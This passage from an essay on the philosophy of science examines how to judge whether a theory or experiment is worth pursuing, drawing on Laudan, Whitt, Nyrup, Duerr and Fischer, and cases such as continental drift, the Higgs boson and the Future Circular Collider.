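Finally, a programme may make little progress because few people work on it. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists worked on it intensively from 1915 until the late 1920s. It then stagnated for about three decades, while most physicists worked on other topics, until a revival in the mid to late 1950s brought more researchers and more results. The example shows that a low rate of progress is weak evidence against a programme that few people have tried. This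 doesn't contradict Laudan, who did not say that a high rate is necessary.

One could try to correct for neglect by dividing each tradition's rate of solving problems by its number of researchers. If 2 people produced the old tradition's 2 solutions in ten years, and 50 people produced the newcomer's 10, the old tradition solved 0.1 problems per researcher per year and the newcomer only 0.02. This compares past productivity more fairly, but it is little guide to what a third person could add to the old tradition. The two who stayed may be unusually able, or may have chosen the only problems that were still easy.

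### Proven and untested fertility

In 1976, a year before Laudan's book appeared, McMullin distinguished a theory's record from its prospects. A theory's proven fertility is its actual success, including how well scientists have used it to deal with anomalies, and McMullin thought this bears on whether to accept the theory. Its untested fertility is its potential for further research, which is high if scientists are likely to find interesting extensions of the theory, use it to solve outstanding problems, connect areas that had seemed unrelated, or open up new ones.

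The structure of DNA had untested fertility when Watson and Crick published it in 1953, and some of that fertility was proven five years later. The structure suggested that the molecule's two strands could separate and that each could serve as a template for a new partner, but nobody had yet tested this. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, moved them to the ordinary form, and measured the density of their DNA. After one round of copying, the density was halfway between heavy and light, as it should be if each new molecule keeps one old strand.

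McMullin's distinction shows what a theory's record leaves out, but Fischer objects that McMullin does not explain what untested fertility is or how to detect it. Saying that a theory is promising if it will probably lead to interesting work does little to help a scientist judge whether it is promising. Fischer also thinks McMullin separates past and future too sharply, since a theory's good record can be a useful, if fallible, guide to its future fertility.

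### Whitt's indices and Rutherford's atom

*Indices of Theory Promise* (Whitt, 1992) gives a more detailed list of signs. It builds on Whitt's doctoral thesis, *The Promise And Pursuit Of Scientific Theories* (1985), which used historical cases, such as the dispute between atoms and affinities, to argue that scientists typically defend their choice of theory by appealing to its promise. As Fischer describes it, the 1992 list combines historical indices, which come from a theory's past performance, with formal indices, which are features the theory has now.

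One historical sign of promise is conceptual viability, which means that scientists have improved the theory's concepts by using them in research. *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (Whitt, 1988) describes three ways to do this. Scientists can make the concepts more exact, borrow concepts from theories in other fields, or increase the theory's consilience, which is its ability to account for many independent phenomena.

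The other historical index is empirical fertility. A theory is fertile if scientists have used it to solve more problems, to solve old problems more accurately, or to deal with new kinds of problem without ad hoc hypotheses (assumptions added only to rescue the theory). Greater accuracy is a useful addition to Laudan's count. The newcomer in the example solved no new problems in the last five years, but if its researchers made their ten earlier solutions much more precise in that time, the count understates its progress.

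Historical indices are no help with a theory that nobody has used yet. For such a theory, Whitt relies on formal indices, which show scientists what they could do next to improve it. One formal index is analogy, which maps relations in a familiar system (the base domain) onto one that scientists are trying to understand (the target domain).

In Ernest Rutherford's model of the hydrogen atom, the base domain was the Solar System. The Sun is far heavier than the planets, and the distances between them are very large compared with the planets' own size. Rutherford inferred that small, light electrons circle a much heavier nucleus at a relatively great distance. The analogy met the four conditions that Whitt sets for a useful one:

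- Specificity: scientists understand the base domain in detail. Rutherford could draw on an advanced understanding of how planets move.
- Validity: what they know about the base domain is well established, as the theory of gravitation was.
- Clarity: the mapping is exact. The nucleus corresponds to the Sun and the electrons to the planets.
- Open-endedness: scientists do not yet know all the respects in which the two systems are alike. Physicists still had to determine many of the quantities in the atomic model.

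The last condition explains why an analogy can stop being a sign of promise. Once scientists have followed up every likeness, the analogy may still be accurate, but it no longer suggests further research.

An analogy can meet all four conditions and still fail in an important respect, as the comparison of the atom with the Solar System did. According to the physics of Rutherford's day, a circling electric charge loses energy as radiation, so the electron should have fallen into the nucleus almost at once. Planets have no comparable problem. In 1913 Niels Bohr addressed the difficulty by proposing that electrons can occupy only certain orbits. The analogy was useful for research partly because physicists could see exactly where it failed, but anyone who had taken its four merits as evidence that atoms really work like planetary systems would have been wrong.

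Whitt's other formal index is an experimental strategy, which includes the auxiliary assumptions scientists need to test a theory. Whitt's example is Dalton's rule that compounds are as simple as possible. Such a strategy is promising if varied evidence supports it, and a powerful new instrument or procedure makes the theory more promising.

By this standard, Dalton's rule looks weak. He based it on the idea that atoms of the same kind repel each other, so that a compound with few like atoms is more stable. The idea belonged to his physical theory of gases, which, according to Chalmers, soon ran into serious trouble. Dalton's atomic theory may well have been worth pursuing despite its strategy. Fischer complains more generally that Whitt does not say what makes an assumption fruitful for experiments or an instrument powerful.

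### Potential coherence and continental drift

In 2014, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer applied Laurence BonJour's coherentism, a general theory of when beliefs are justified, to theories that are still unfinished. Coherentism holds that a belief is justified by its place in a coherent system of beliefs. A system is coherent if its parts are consistent, many inferences connect them, and some of them explain others.

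Šešelja and Straßer assess whether to accept a theory by looking at how coherent it is now, and whether to pursue it by looking at its potential coherence, meaning how coherent it could become with further work. They compare a new theory to a painter's first sketch of a landscape, which cannot compete with finished paintings but may already have strengths that make a good painting likely.

Their criteria fit Wegener's theory of continental drift well. Wegener held that the continents had once formed a single land mass, which broke into pieces that drifted apart through the ocean floor. If true, this could explain why similar fossils turn up on continents now separated by an ocean, and why the geological structures along matching coastlines correspond. All these explanations depended on a single claim, so the theory was highly unified. It also connected to physics and seismology, so researchers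 in those fields could contribute.

The theory had a serious gap, however, because nobody knew of a force that could move continents. For such cases, Šešelja and Straßer add a criterion they call programmatic character. A theory has it if researchers have a framework of ideas and methods that lets them continue despite the theory's problems and work systematically towards solving them. According to Šešelja and colleagues, people should also consider what a theory fails to explain when deciding whether to accept it, but focus more on its programmatic character when deciding whether to pursue it. They apply a similar test to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which can be worth pursuing only if there is a method to guide it.

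Earth scientists had ways to investigate the missing force. In the early 1930s, the Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz and the American geologists Richard Field and Harry Hess took part in expeditions whose results pointed to an uneven distribution of heat and radioactive material inside the Earth. Vening Meinesz concluded that slow currents must develop there, and these might carry continents along. The discovery came too late to justify anyone's choice in the 1910s or 1920s, but researchers could already say how they would look for a cause, which was what mattered then.

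This account relies heavily on programmatic character, but Fischer points out that programmatic character has no equivalent in BonJour's theory. Consistency, inferential connections and explanations are relations between the claims in a system. A method for studying the Earth's interior adds to what geologists can do, but it does not make Wegener's claims fit together any better. Šešelja and Straßer also need the criterion precisely for theories that are not very coherent at present, so they cannot treat it as part of coherence.

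They could reply that a good method makes a theory more likely to become coherent. That seems true, but it makes programmatic character a means to future justification, not a kind of justification. Fischer thinks it fits better among Fleisher's inquisitive reasons, which can favour work on a theory without supporting the theory. He adds that the criteria may conflict. The more tightly a theory's central claims are connected, the harder it is for researchers to change one of them. Wegener's theory was unified because everything in it depended on drift, so very little of it would survive without drift.

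Potential coherence is easy to claim, because almost any vague theory could explain a great deal if somebody filled in the details. Wegener, however, could name the fossils and rock formations that continental drift would explain, and critics could check them.

### Which virtues matter before the evidence is in

Other philosophers base their lists on the qualities scientists value in theories generally. Douglas argued in 2013 that scope, simplicity and potential explanatory power matter in deciding what to pursue, while consistency and agreement with the evidence matter more in deciding what to accept.

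Darwin's theory of evolution and Einstein's special theory of relativity both had scope and explanatory power early on, because each would explain seemingly unrelated facts by a single origin. Darwin traced a wide range of facts about living things to common ancestry. Einstein traced several apparent coincidences in the physics of the ether, including the contraction of moving bodies, to the structure of space and time. Duerr and Fischer think the prospect of such explanations justified work on both theories, although scientists rightly asked for stricter evidence before accepting them.

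Duerr and Fischer adopt Douglas's suggestion that such virtues can guide pursuit, but they reject her division of the virtues into minimum requirements and desirable extras. They think that the division assumes too narrowly that science aims at truth, and that Douglas's arguments for it apply only to acceptance. Scientists choosing what to work on often have only hints and rules of thumb, so Duerr and Fischer do not rank the virtues in advance. They also count agreement with any available evidence as a sign of promise.

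Because of this flexibility, two competent scientists can use the same list of criteria and disagree, as Kuhn thought astronomers did over Copernicus. The Copernican system explained the general pattern of the planets' motions more simply than Ptolemy's, but calculating the planets' positions was no simpler in one system than in the other.

Scientists can sometimes make firmer judgements with criteria that apply only in their own field. In physics, the correspondence principle requires roughly that quantum theories agree with classical physics for large systems. A physicist can use it to reject some proposals immediately, which nobody could do with a general preference for simple theories. But it does not help in choosing between a proposal in physics and one in biology.

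### A theory's promise depends on its experiments

Most of these signs assume that somebody will be able to test the theory. But philosophers have written far more about promising theories than about promising experiments, as if an experiment were worth doing exactly when the theory behind it is worth pursuing. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer 2025) and the later *Scientific Promise* argue against this view of experiments.

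A theory that scores well on every other criterion may still have little promise if nobody can test it. With current technology, physicists would need a collider about 10¹⁰ metres across, roughly a tenth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to study gravity at the scale where it should affect individual particles. Experimenters therefore can't test a theory whose only distinctive predictions concern that scale, however simple or unified it is. The bacterial theory of ulcers was much more promising in this respect because doctors already had the means to test it.

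Experiments can also be worth doing for reasons that have little to do with any one theory. A facility may serve many research questions, and building it may produce instruments useful elsewhere. In 1820 André-Marie Ampère had no hypothesis to test when he moved a magnetic needle around a wire carrying an electric current. He was looking for a rule, and found that the needle always turned at right angles to the wire.

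Fischer therefore proposes a separate list of experimental virtues. Four of them increase what scientists can expect to learn:

- A clear signal. The experimenters can isolate the phenomenon from background noise, or measure the noise separately and subtract it.
- Precision. Repeated measurements agree closely. This makes a result more informative, although precise measurements can all be wrong by the same amount.
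- Directness. The experimenters need few theoretical assumptions to get from what they observe to what they want to know. Indirect observation does no harm if the assumptions are well established.
- Broad sensitivity. The apparatus responds to many different conditions, so it can reveal things that nobody expected.

Broad sensitivity is especially valuable for a new field. Radio astronomers at the Mullard observatory in England discovered pulsars in 1967 because their telescope had unusually fast recorders, which let them notice rapid pulses they had not been looking for. Researchers can also test an apparatus that responds to many things on a known phenomenon before using it to look for an unknown one. In the 1970s, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Others failed to repeat the result, and Weber replied that they had done the experiment wrongly. Physicists could not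 settle the dispute with such a test because they had no known gravitational wave on which to try either side's equipment. They first detected gravitational waves directly in 2015, with much larger instruments.

Two further virtues, simplicity and continuity with earlier experiments, keep costs down. Physicists can test a very precise prediction about the electron's magnetism using equipment the size of a small car, including a Penning trap, which holds single charged particles in place. Continuity lets a team reuse skills and equipment. Stephen Myers, an accelerator engineer, illustrates its value with two colliders that began operating in 1989. The Stanford Linear Collider was the first of its kind, and its builders struggled to reach the collision rates they wanted. The Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was much larger but had a familiar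 circular design, and it soon overtook the Stanford machine. Myers was not a neutral judge, since he spent much of his career at CERN and was defending plans for another circular collider.

These virtues conflict too. Reducing noise usually makes an experiment more complicated, and an apparatus that measures one quantity with extreme precision may be useless for anything else. The right balance depends on the purpose. To test a definite hypothesis, scientists mainly need a clear and precise result. For exploratory work like Ampère's, they may accept less precision so that they can vary more conditions.

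"Simple" is as ambiguous for experiments as it is for theories. It may mean that the equipment is easy to build, or that the result is easy to interpret, as with Meselson and Stahl's measurements of DNA. Fischer admits that most of the virtues he lists come from physics, and that researchers in other fields would add their own, such as statistical power in studies of language and the brain. He also accepts that there may be no meaningful way to rank two experiments on very different questions.

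### A checklist of signs

Almost all the theories in these examples succeeded in the end, which makes the signs look more reliable than they may be. A better test would include theories that showed the same signs and failed. Chalmers mentions one, the mid-nineteenth-century theory that light is a wave in an elastic ether. It was the only way physicists could then explain the known behaviour of light, but the ether does not exist. Whether people can use such signs to predict success is a separate question, which researchers have studied by comparing reviewers' scores with later results.

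The signs also overlap. Wegener's single claim that continents drift gave his theory unity, scope and explanatory power, so a reviewer who awarded points for each would count much the same merit three times. Reviewers can more safely use the list to identify what a theory's supporters have not yet shown.

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| High rate of progress | Researchers have recently been finding problems they can solve | That the pace will last, or that a slower rival lacks anything except researchers |
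| Past growth in concepts and accuracy | The theory has stood up to use and scientists can refine it | Anything about a theory that nobody has used |
| Untested fertility | Which extensions and connections remain to be explored | How likely they are to work |
| A good analogy | Where to start, and which quantities to look for | That the two systems are alike in respects nobody has checked |
| An experimental strategy | Testing can begin | That the auxiliary assumptions are true |
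| Potential coherence | Separate facts would fit together if the theory were right | That the theory is right |
| Programmatic character | Researchers have a method for attacking the theory's known problems | That the method will succeed |
| Scope, simplicity and explanatory power | What scientists would gain if the theory worked out | How to choose between a simple theory and one that explains more |
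| Experimental virtues | A test would be informative and practical | That the question is worth the money |

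## Weighing expected gain against cost, and deciding when to stop

A theory may show several signs of promise and still not be worth working on, because the work would take too many resources or the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. Van 't Hoff made a similar point when he complained that the kinetic-molecular theory barely paid 4 per cent interest. Some philosophers take this financial comparison seriously and treat research as an investment that yields knowledge.

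### Peirce's economy of research

The idea goes back to Peirce, who worked for many years as a scientist on the US government's coastal survey. In 1879 he published a "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes it as an economic model for selecting research projects and thinks it may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

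In a later manuscript, available on FromThePage, Peirce wrote that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while verifying even one is very costly. He counted the cost in "money, time, energy, thought", a phrase that *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022) quotes as his usual standard of testability.

Peirce concluded that scientists should sometimes begin with an improbable hypothesis. If they can test it quickly, they lose little time when it turns out to be false. People who have lost their keys do the same when they check their coat pockets before driving back to the office, even if the keys are more likely to be at the office.

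### A formula for pursuit-worthiness

Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, develops a decision-theoretic version of Peirce's idea that he had first published in 2015. Fischer gives the general form. The pursuit-worthiness *PW* of a research project *R* is its expected epistemic gain *EEG* minus its cost *C*:

*PW*(*R*) = *EEG*(*R*) − *C*(*R*).

To find the expected epistemic gain, we list the project's possible outcomes, multiply the knowledge each would bring (*g*) by its probability (*p*), and add up the results:

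*EEG*(*R*) = *p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + …

Suppose that a scientist can join either an established programme or a new one, and that we can measure knowledge and cost in the same arbitrary units.

| | Established programme | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gain if it succeeds | 10 | 100 |
| Gain if it fails | 0 | 2 |
| Expected gain | 6 | 11.8 |
| Cost | 4 | 5 |
| Pursuit-worthiness | 2 | 6.8 |

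The newcomer will probably fail, but it is still the better choice because success would be worth so much. This holds unless its chance of success falls below about 0.051. This gives one answer to the problem of innovation, because the first scientists to join a new programme don't need to think it likely to succeed or wait for the record of solved problems that Laudan's rate of progress requires.

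The probabilities in the formula are conditional on somebody doing the work. Fischer points out that each combines the chance that the result is there to find with the chance that the research would find it. The newcomer's 0.1 might come from a 0.2 chance that its main idea is right and a 0.5 chance that, if so, the work will show it. A better instrument that raised the second figure to 0.9 would raise the newcomer's score from 6.8 to about 14.6 without making the idea any more likely to be true.

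Nyrup divides the outcomes more finely, into six. At the end of a project, scientists may accept the hypothesis, reject it or suspend judgement, and in each case it may be true or false. The gain from each outcome depends on what they thought before they started. In this simple model, scientists who had already accepted a true hypothesis can learn nothing new by testing it further. But if they come to doubt a hypothesis they have accepted, they have more reason to investigate it, because they may find they were wrong.

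Nyrup also uses the model to reconstruct Peirce's advice about improbable hypotheses. Imagine a hypothesis that is hard to confirm but easy to refute. If it is true, the research has a 0.1 chance of showing this, for a gain of 10. If it is false, the research has a 0.9 chance of showing that, for a gain of 4. We can ignore misleading results. When the hypothesis has a 0.5 chance of being true, the expected gain is

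0.5 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.3.

When its chance of being true is only 0.1, the expected gain rises to about 3.3.

This result depends on fixing the gain from a refutation at 4, but we usually learn less by refuting a hypothesis we already thought was probably false. If the gain from refuting the less probable hypothesis were 2 instead of 4, its expected gain would be about 1.7, and the more probable hypothesis would be better to test. Peirce's advice is therefore safest when the quick test is also cheap, because the test can then be worthwhile even if we learn little from it.

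### Where the formula breaks down

Subtracting cost from gain requires a common unit, and nobody knows how many dollars or working hours a proof or a new particle is worth. Nyrup therefore leaves cost out of the basic model, then considers three ways to bring it back, one of which is subtraction. Another is to divide the expected gain by the cost, which avoids the need for a common unit but can rank projects differently. Suppose project A has an expected gain of 12 and a cost of 4, while project B has an expected gain of 20 and a cost of 10. B ranks higher under subtraction, by 10 to 8, but A ranks higher under division, by 3 to 2.

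Whether A or B is better depends on what else the money could fund. A funder with a budget of 12 who can find three projects like A should fund all three, for a total gain of 36. If there is only one such project, B is the better choice. This supports Nyrup's third method, which is to fix the budget first and then look for the set of projects within it that has the highest expected gain. Funders still have to compare different kinds of knowledge, but they don't have to put a price on them.

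Some choices are easy even without a common unit for gain and cost. Fischer notes that scientists should take the cheaper of two projects if they have equal expected gains, and the one with the higher expected gain if they cost the same. The choice is hard when one project offers more knowledge but costs more money.

A second difficulty is that the probabilities are hard to estimate. The ranking in the example changes if the newcomer's chance of success is 0.05 instead of 0.1, and hardly anyone could tell these figures apart for a young theory. The ranking also changes if success would bring less than 52 units of knowledge instead of 100. A supporter can therefore put the newcomer ahead by choosing convenient numbers. It is more honest to calculate the thresholds and ask whether there is good reason to think the newcomer exceeds them.

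The formula also leaves out any outcome that nobody has thought of. In 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were calibrating a radio antenna and could not get rid of a background noise, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. No estimate of the antenna's scientific value could have included this discovery. Some projects also yield gains that are not tied to any particular outcome. Fischer cites an objection by Vijay and Arrabito that a genome database may prove valuable only years later, when researchers use it for purposes its builders never considered.

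Finally, scientists may change their minds about how much a result is worth, either because they learn more about it, as Penzias and Wilson did, or because the research changes the standards by which they judge it. According to Fischer, followers of Aristotle's physics did not think Galileo's telescope observations were worth pursuing, but the observations helped to overthrow that physics and were clearly worth pursuing by the standards of the physics that replaced it.

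King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, doubts that a formal model can help much, because scientists cannot put real values into it and it provides no way to arrive at them, which is what most people who discuss pursuit-worthiness want. King adds that Nyrup's 2015 formula has no separate terms for an idea's novelty or how easily scientists can test it. This complaint applies less to Nyrup's thesis, which has separate terms for the chances of reliable and misleading results. The objection about values is harder to answer. Nyrup does not claim that scientists should calculate such scores, and offers the model as a way to see how the considerations fit together.

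### Comparing virtues instead of adding scores

In Duerr and Fischer's virtue-economic account, an evaluator still compares gains and costs, but by reasoned judgement instead of a sum. To estimate an idea's benefits, the evaluator asks which theoretical virtues it would probably have if the work went well, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena.

The costs are the mental effort of developing an idea, and the idea's virtues indicate these too. Scientists find an idea easier to develop if its mathematics is simple or if it fits with what they already know. For instance, the theory that combined Darwinian evolution with genetics let zoologists and palaeontologists contribute what they had learned in their own fields. An idea also takes less effort to develop if it comes with a plan for improving it, as Newton's account of the planets did. Duerr and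 Fischer leave out financial costs, although they think a broader version of their account could include them.

They imagine the evaluator as an ideal scientist who knows all the relevant current science, cares only about the aims of science, and pursues them by the best means. Real evaluators deserve attention to the extent that they come close to this ideal. Each evaluator ranks the virtues by importance, then checks the ranking against scientific achievements they admire and their general views about science. If the ranking would have put a failed theory ahead of general relativity, the evaluator must change the ranking or stop treating general relativity as a model of good science. Philosophers call the result of such mutual adjustment a reflective equilibrium.

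Two competent evaluators may still disagree. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions, but Einstein thought it lacked internal coherence and did not fit with the rest of physics, and Bohr disagreed. Duerr and Fischer consider such disagreements rational, but expect most evaluators to reach similar rankings because they admire similar achievements.

This expectation seems optimistic. The most admired theories tend to have almost every virtue, so one can learn little from them about how much simplicity to give up for greater scope. They are more informative when they had serious rivals, as Duerr and Fischer point out, but then their superiority may have been open to dispute. The philosopher J. Brian Pitts has argued that an alternative to general relativity was more worth pursuing until the late 1910s, if one gives moderate weight to simplicity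 and to agreement with earlier physics. An evaluator who uses general relativity to calibrate a ranking may therefore be relying on the theory's later success, which nobody knew about at the time.

The account still improves on the bare formula in one respect. An evaluator who says that a theory would explain more but be harder to develop gives colleagues something definite to criticise, while a score of 6.8 alone would leave them much less to discuss.

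### How an analogy lowers the cost

Nyrup argued in a 2020 paper that an analogy can reduce the work needed to develop a theory. His example is the liquid drop model, in which physicists treat an atomic nucleus as if it were a drop of liquid. They already knew how to describe a drop in terms of its volume and surface, and could apply similar reasoning to the nucleus.

As Fischer explains, Nyrup distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Understanding-why is understanding why a phenomenon occurs, such as why some nuclei split. Understanding-with is the ability to use a theory or model to produce explanations. It usually takes a long time to acquire, but scientists familiar with liquid drops can bring much of it to the study of nuclei.

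In the earlier example, if a good analogy reduced the newcomer's cost from 5 to 3, its score would rise from 6.8 to 8.8. It would then fall behind the established programme only if its chance of success were below about 0.031, rather than about 0.051. But the saving may be smaller than it first appears if scientists later have to undo assumptions that the analogy led them to make.

### Duties to ask a question, and duties not to

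Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa (2022) start from criticism instead of investment. They want to know when we can fairly blame scientists for asking a question or for failing to ask it. Fischer sets out the two kinds of rule they propose:

- An obligation. If a question has a certain desirable feature, then some scientists who have the necessary capabilities should pursue it.
- A prohibition. If a question has a certain defect, then no scientist should pursue it.

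In a pandemic, some of the scientists who can develop a vaccine ought to do so. No one ought to do an experiment that makes animals suffer unnecessarily. Stronger considerations can override both kinds of duty, so a scientist may neglect one urgent question to work on a more urgent one.

Duerr and Fischer object that most projects have both good features and defects, and that the rules give no way to weigh them. For example, the rules do not settle whether scientists should develop a vaccine if they can do so only by harming animals. They also think that cost is a more useful notion than capability. A question that nobody can yet answer may still be worth pursuing, depending on how much it would cost to acquire the necessary skills.

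These are good objections if we want a method for choosing between projects. But on the formula, a large enough gain in knowledge could outweigh any amount of cruelty, while a prohibition at least puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to do the experiment. The virtue-economic account doesn't address such cases, because it counts only cognitive benefits and costs. A funder could sensibly use prohibitions to exclude projects that nobody should carry out, and then compare the rest.

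### The value of a pilot

So far we have treated whether to pursue a project as a single decision, but scientists can often do a small part of the work first and then decide whether to go on. In a pilot study, they try out the methods of a planned experiment on a small scale, which helps them find problems and estimate what the full study would cost and what they would learn from it.

A pilot can make a bad investment worthwhile. Suppose that a project has a 0.05 chance of being viable, and that a viable project brings a gain of 100 if somebody completes it. The full cost is 8, so the project scores

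0.05 × 100 − 8 = −3,

and nobody should commit to all of it. But suppose that the first unit of cost pays for a pilot, which 80 per cent of viable projects pass and only 10 per cent of the others.

Of 1,000 projects of this kind, 50 are viable, and 40 of those pass the pilot. Another 95 pass although they are not viable. A funder who continues only with the 135 that passed pays 1,000 for the pilots and 7 × 135 = 945 for the remaining work. The 40 successes bring a gain of 4,000, so the net gain is 2,055, or about 2.1 per project piloted.

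The pilot is valuable only because the funder is prepared to stop projects that fail it. If the funder continued every project regardless of the result, the average score would be −3 again. Stopping does mean abandoning 10 viable projects that failed their pilots, but only about 1 in 86 of the failed projects is viable, compared with about 3 in 10 of those that passed.

The pilot does not have to be very accurate either. Even if 40 per cent of the hopeless projects passed it, the strategy would still roughly break even. But the pilot does have to test what is in doubt. A small trial may show that a method works in the laboratory without showing whether it will work at the scale scientists need.

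### When should scientists give up?

Scientists end some experiments because they have the answer they were looking for. Particle physicists normally claim a discovery once their data reach "5 sigma", meaning that data at least as extreme would have a probability of about 0.0000003 if the particle did not exist. After that, more data may help them describe the particle but will add little to the evidence that it exists. As Fischer notes, scientists may also end an experiment without an answer because the knowledge they can still expect no longer justifies the cost.

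Peirce thought scientists should shift their effort gradually. In a passage reprinted in *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), he describes working on two inquiries at rates that keep them equally rewarding, until neither is more rewarding than a third. On this view, scientists should leave a programme when another month on it would yield less than a month on something else. The months already spent are irrelevant because they cannot be recovered.

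Lakatos proposed judging a programme by its record. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and experiments confirm at least some of them. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts others have already found. Nyrup points out that Lakatos used words like "accept" and "reject" in an unusual sense. Rejecting a programme meant deciding to stop working on it once a more progressive rival had overtaken it, and implied nothing about whether its theories were false.

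Lakatos allowed a programme a long series of failures as long as it occasionally made a successful new prediction and its supporters changed it according to a plan instead of patching it at random.

Feyerabend objected that such a rule never requires anyone to stop unless it sets a time limit, because a degenerating programme may recover next year. He added that any limit would be arbitrary, since scientists who may wait ten years can ask why they may not wait eleven. The history of general relativity gives this objection some support, because a funder who had allowed the theory twenty years without much progress would have abandoned it before its revival in the 1950s.

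Lakatos admitted that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its poor record, but he thought that journals and funders could refuse to support such work. This leaves funders with the problem of deciding how long to wait.

The economic approach offers a partial answer. Suppose a programme has an even chance of being viable. If it is viable, it has a 1 in 2 chance each year of producing a result worth 20, and otherwise it will never produce one. Each year of work costs 1.5. Every year without a result makes it less likely that the programme is viable.

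| Years without a result | Chance that the programme is viable | Expected gain from one more year | Worth the cost of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/5 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1.1 | No |

The funder should stop after three years without a result. This limit follows from the estimates, and the funder can announce it in advance.

The programme's supporters may reply that good research takes time, and that even a viable programme would have only a 1 in 10 chance of success each year. Failure in the first three years would then be weak evidence against it. But each year of work would also be less likely to produce anything, and so would be worth less. The expected gain from the first year would be only 1, which is less than the year's cost, so the funder should never have begun. To justify continuing, the supporters must also claim that success would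 be worth much more. If it were worth 100, the funder should continue for seventeen years.

Feyerabend's objection still partly holds, because we moved the limit from three years to seventeen by changing two numbers that nobody can measure. The calculation at least shows supporters what they have to defend when they ask for more time.

### Particle physics after the Higgs boson

The search for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s, shows how scientists can sometimes avoid relying on invented probabilities. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider at CERN partly to look for it. Fischer explains that if the Higgs boson had not appeared there, some other new phenomenon would have had to take its place. Otherwise the theory would have violated unitarity, a basic principle of quantum mechanics that requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to 1. The physicist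 Sally Dawson recalls that this reasoning had a huge influence on the field in the 1980s.

Philosophers call the search for the Higgs boson a no-lose situation. Suppose that finding the Higgs boson was worth 100 and finding something else in its place was worth 80. The expected gain was between 80 and 100 however likely the Higgs boson was, so physicists did not have to agree on its probability. They only had to trust the theoretical argument that there was something to find, and the collider's ability to detect it.

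Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012. The discovery was a triumph for the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every fundamental force except gravity. It also disappointed many physicists, who had hoped for signs of something beyond that theory. They had expected new particles because the mass of the Higgs boson seemed to depend on an implausibly exact balance between separate quantities, which new particles within the collider's energy range would have explained. None have appeared, and physicists have lost much of their confidence in this argument.

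Supersymmetry, which gives each known particle a heavier partner, was the most popular theory of this kind. As searches at the collider failed to find the partners, some physicists turned to more complicated versions with extra particles. King describes one such version, which offers a candidate for dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity affects galaxies. In 2018 researchers tried 25 million combinations of values for its adjustable quantities, and only about 2,500 agreed with existing data.

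This looks like degeneration by Lakatos's test, since physicists made the changes to escape failed predictions. King still considers the model worth pursuing, because the collider can test the remaining combinations at little extra cost and a discovery would be enormously important. Lakatos judges the programme's record, while King looks at the cost of the next step. King's approach is the better guide to whether physicists should analyse data they are collecting anyway, but the poor record matters more when someone asks for a new machine.

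CERN has been planning such a machine, the Future Circular Collider, which would occupy a tunnel about 91 kilometres long. King gives its cost as 15 billion Swiss francs, and Fischer as at least 30 billion dollars. The lower figure probably covers only the first of the two colliders that would use the tunnel. The first could start in the late 2040s and the second in the 2070s. The second could reach about seven times the energy of the present collider.

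This time no discovery is guaranteed. King reports that no widely accepted argument shows that new particles must exist within the new machine's range, and the Standard Model might remain accurate far beyond it. The machine's designers therefore emphasise that it would allow the broadest possible field of research. That is a reasonable aim when nobody knows what to look for, but it makes the expected gain very hard to estimate. Feasibility studies can show whether engineers can build the collider, but not whether it would find new particles.

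Fischer adds that if no large collider follows the present one, young physicists will have nothing to train on, and the field may lose skills that it could not easily recover. The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas suggests that such losses can be expensive. Construction started in 1991 and stopped two years later, after the projected costs had soared. Myers, the accelerator engineer, blames this partly on the choice of a site with no existing accelerators, since a laboratory needs decades to build up the equipment and experience. The risk of losing skills is therefore a reason to continue, but supporters of any large programme can make the same argument, so it does not by itself show that this one deserves the money more than others do.

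Physicists have changed what they look for in a model. King argues that they used to favour simple and general theories, but now have good reason to work on "ugly" ones, which are complicated, narrow or made up to solve a single problem. Such a model must offer a possible solution to an existing problem. Beyond that, it is enough if physicists can test it soon and easily, or if it takes a radically new approach.

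The idea that gravity repels antimatter contradicted general relativity, and hardly anyone expected it to be true. It was still worth testing, because CERN was already producing antimatter and the test was simple in principle. Researchers trapped atoms of antihydrogen in a container, opened it at the top and bottom, and counted how many left each way. If antimatter falls as ordinary matter does, about 80 per cent should leave through the bottom. The results, published in 2023, ruled out a repulsion as strong as ordinary gravity. Other physicists have searched a discarded piece of beam pipe from a CERN collider for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, mainly because the pipe was available.

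The relaxion is an example of the second reason. In 2015 three physicists proposed that a new field had changed slowly in the early universe until it fixed the mass of the Higgs boson at its present value. The simplest version fits badly with cosmology because it requires the early universe to have grown by a factor of about 2.7 around 10³³ times in succession, whereas in most models it did so some 50 or 60 times. But it was a new kind of solution to an old problem, and many physicists began working on variants that might avoid the difficulty.

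Tests that cost little money can still take a lot of work. In 2015 an experiment at CERN found hints that certain particles decay into electrons more often than into muons, which are similar but heavier. The Standard Model predicts equal rates. The hints grew stronger by 2021 but didn't reach 5 sigma, and theorists proposed many models to explain them. Later analyses agreed with the Standard Model. Working on those models may still have been a reasonable choice, since a real effect would have been a major discovery. But it also took up the theorists' time, which is easy to overlook when the data are free.

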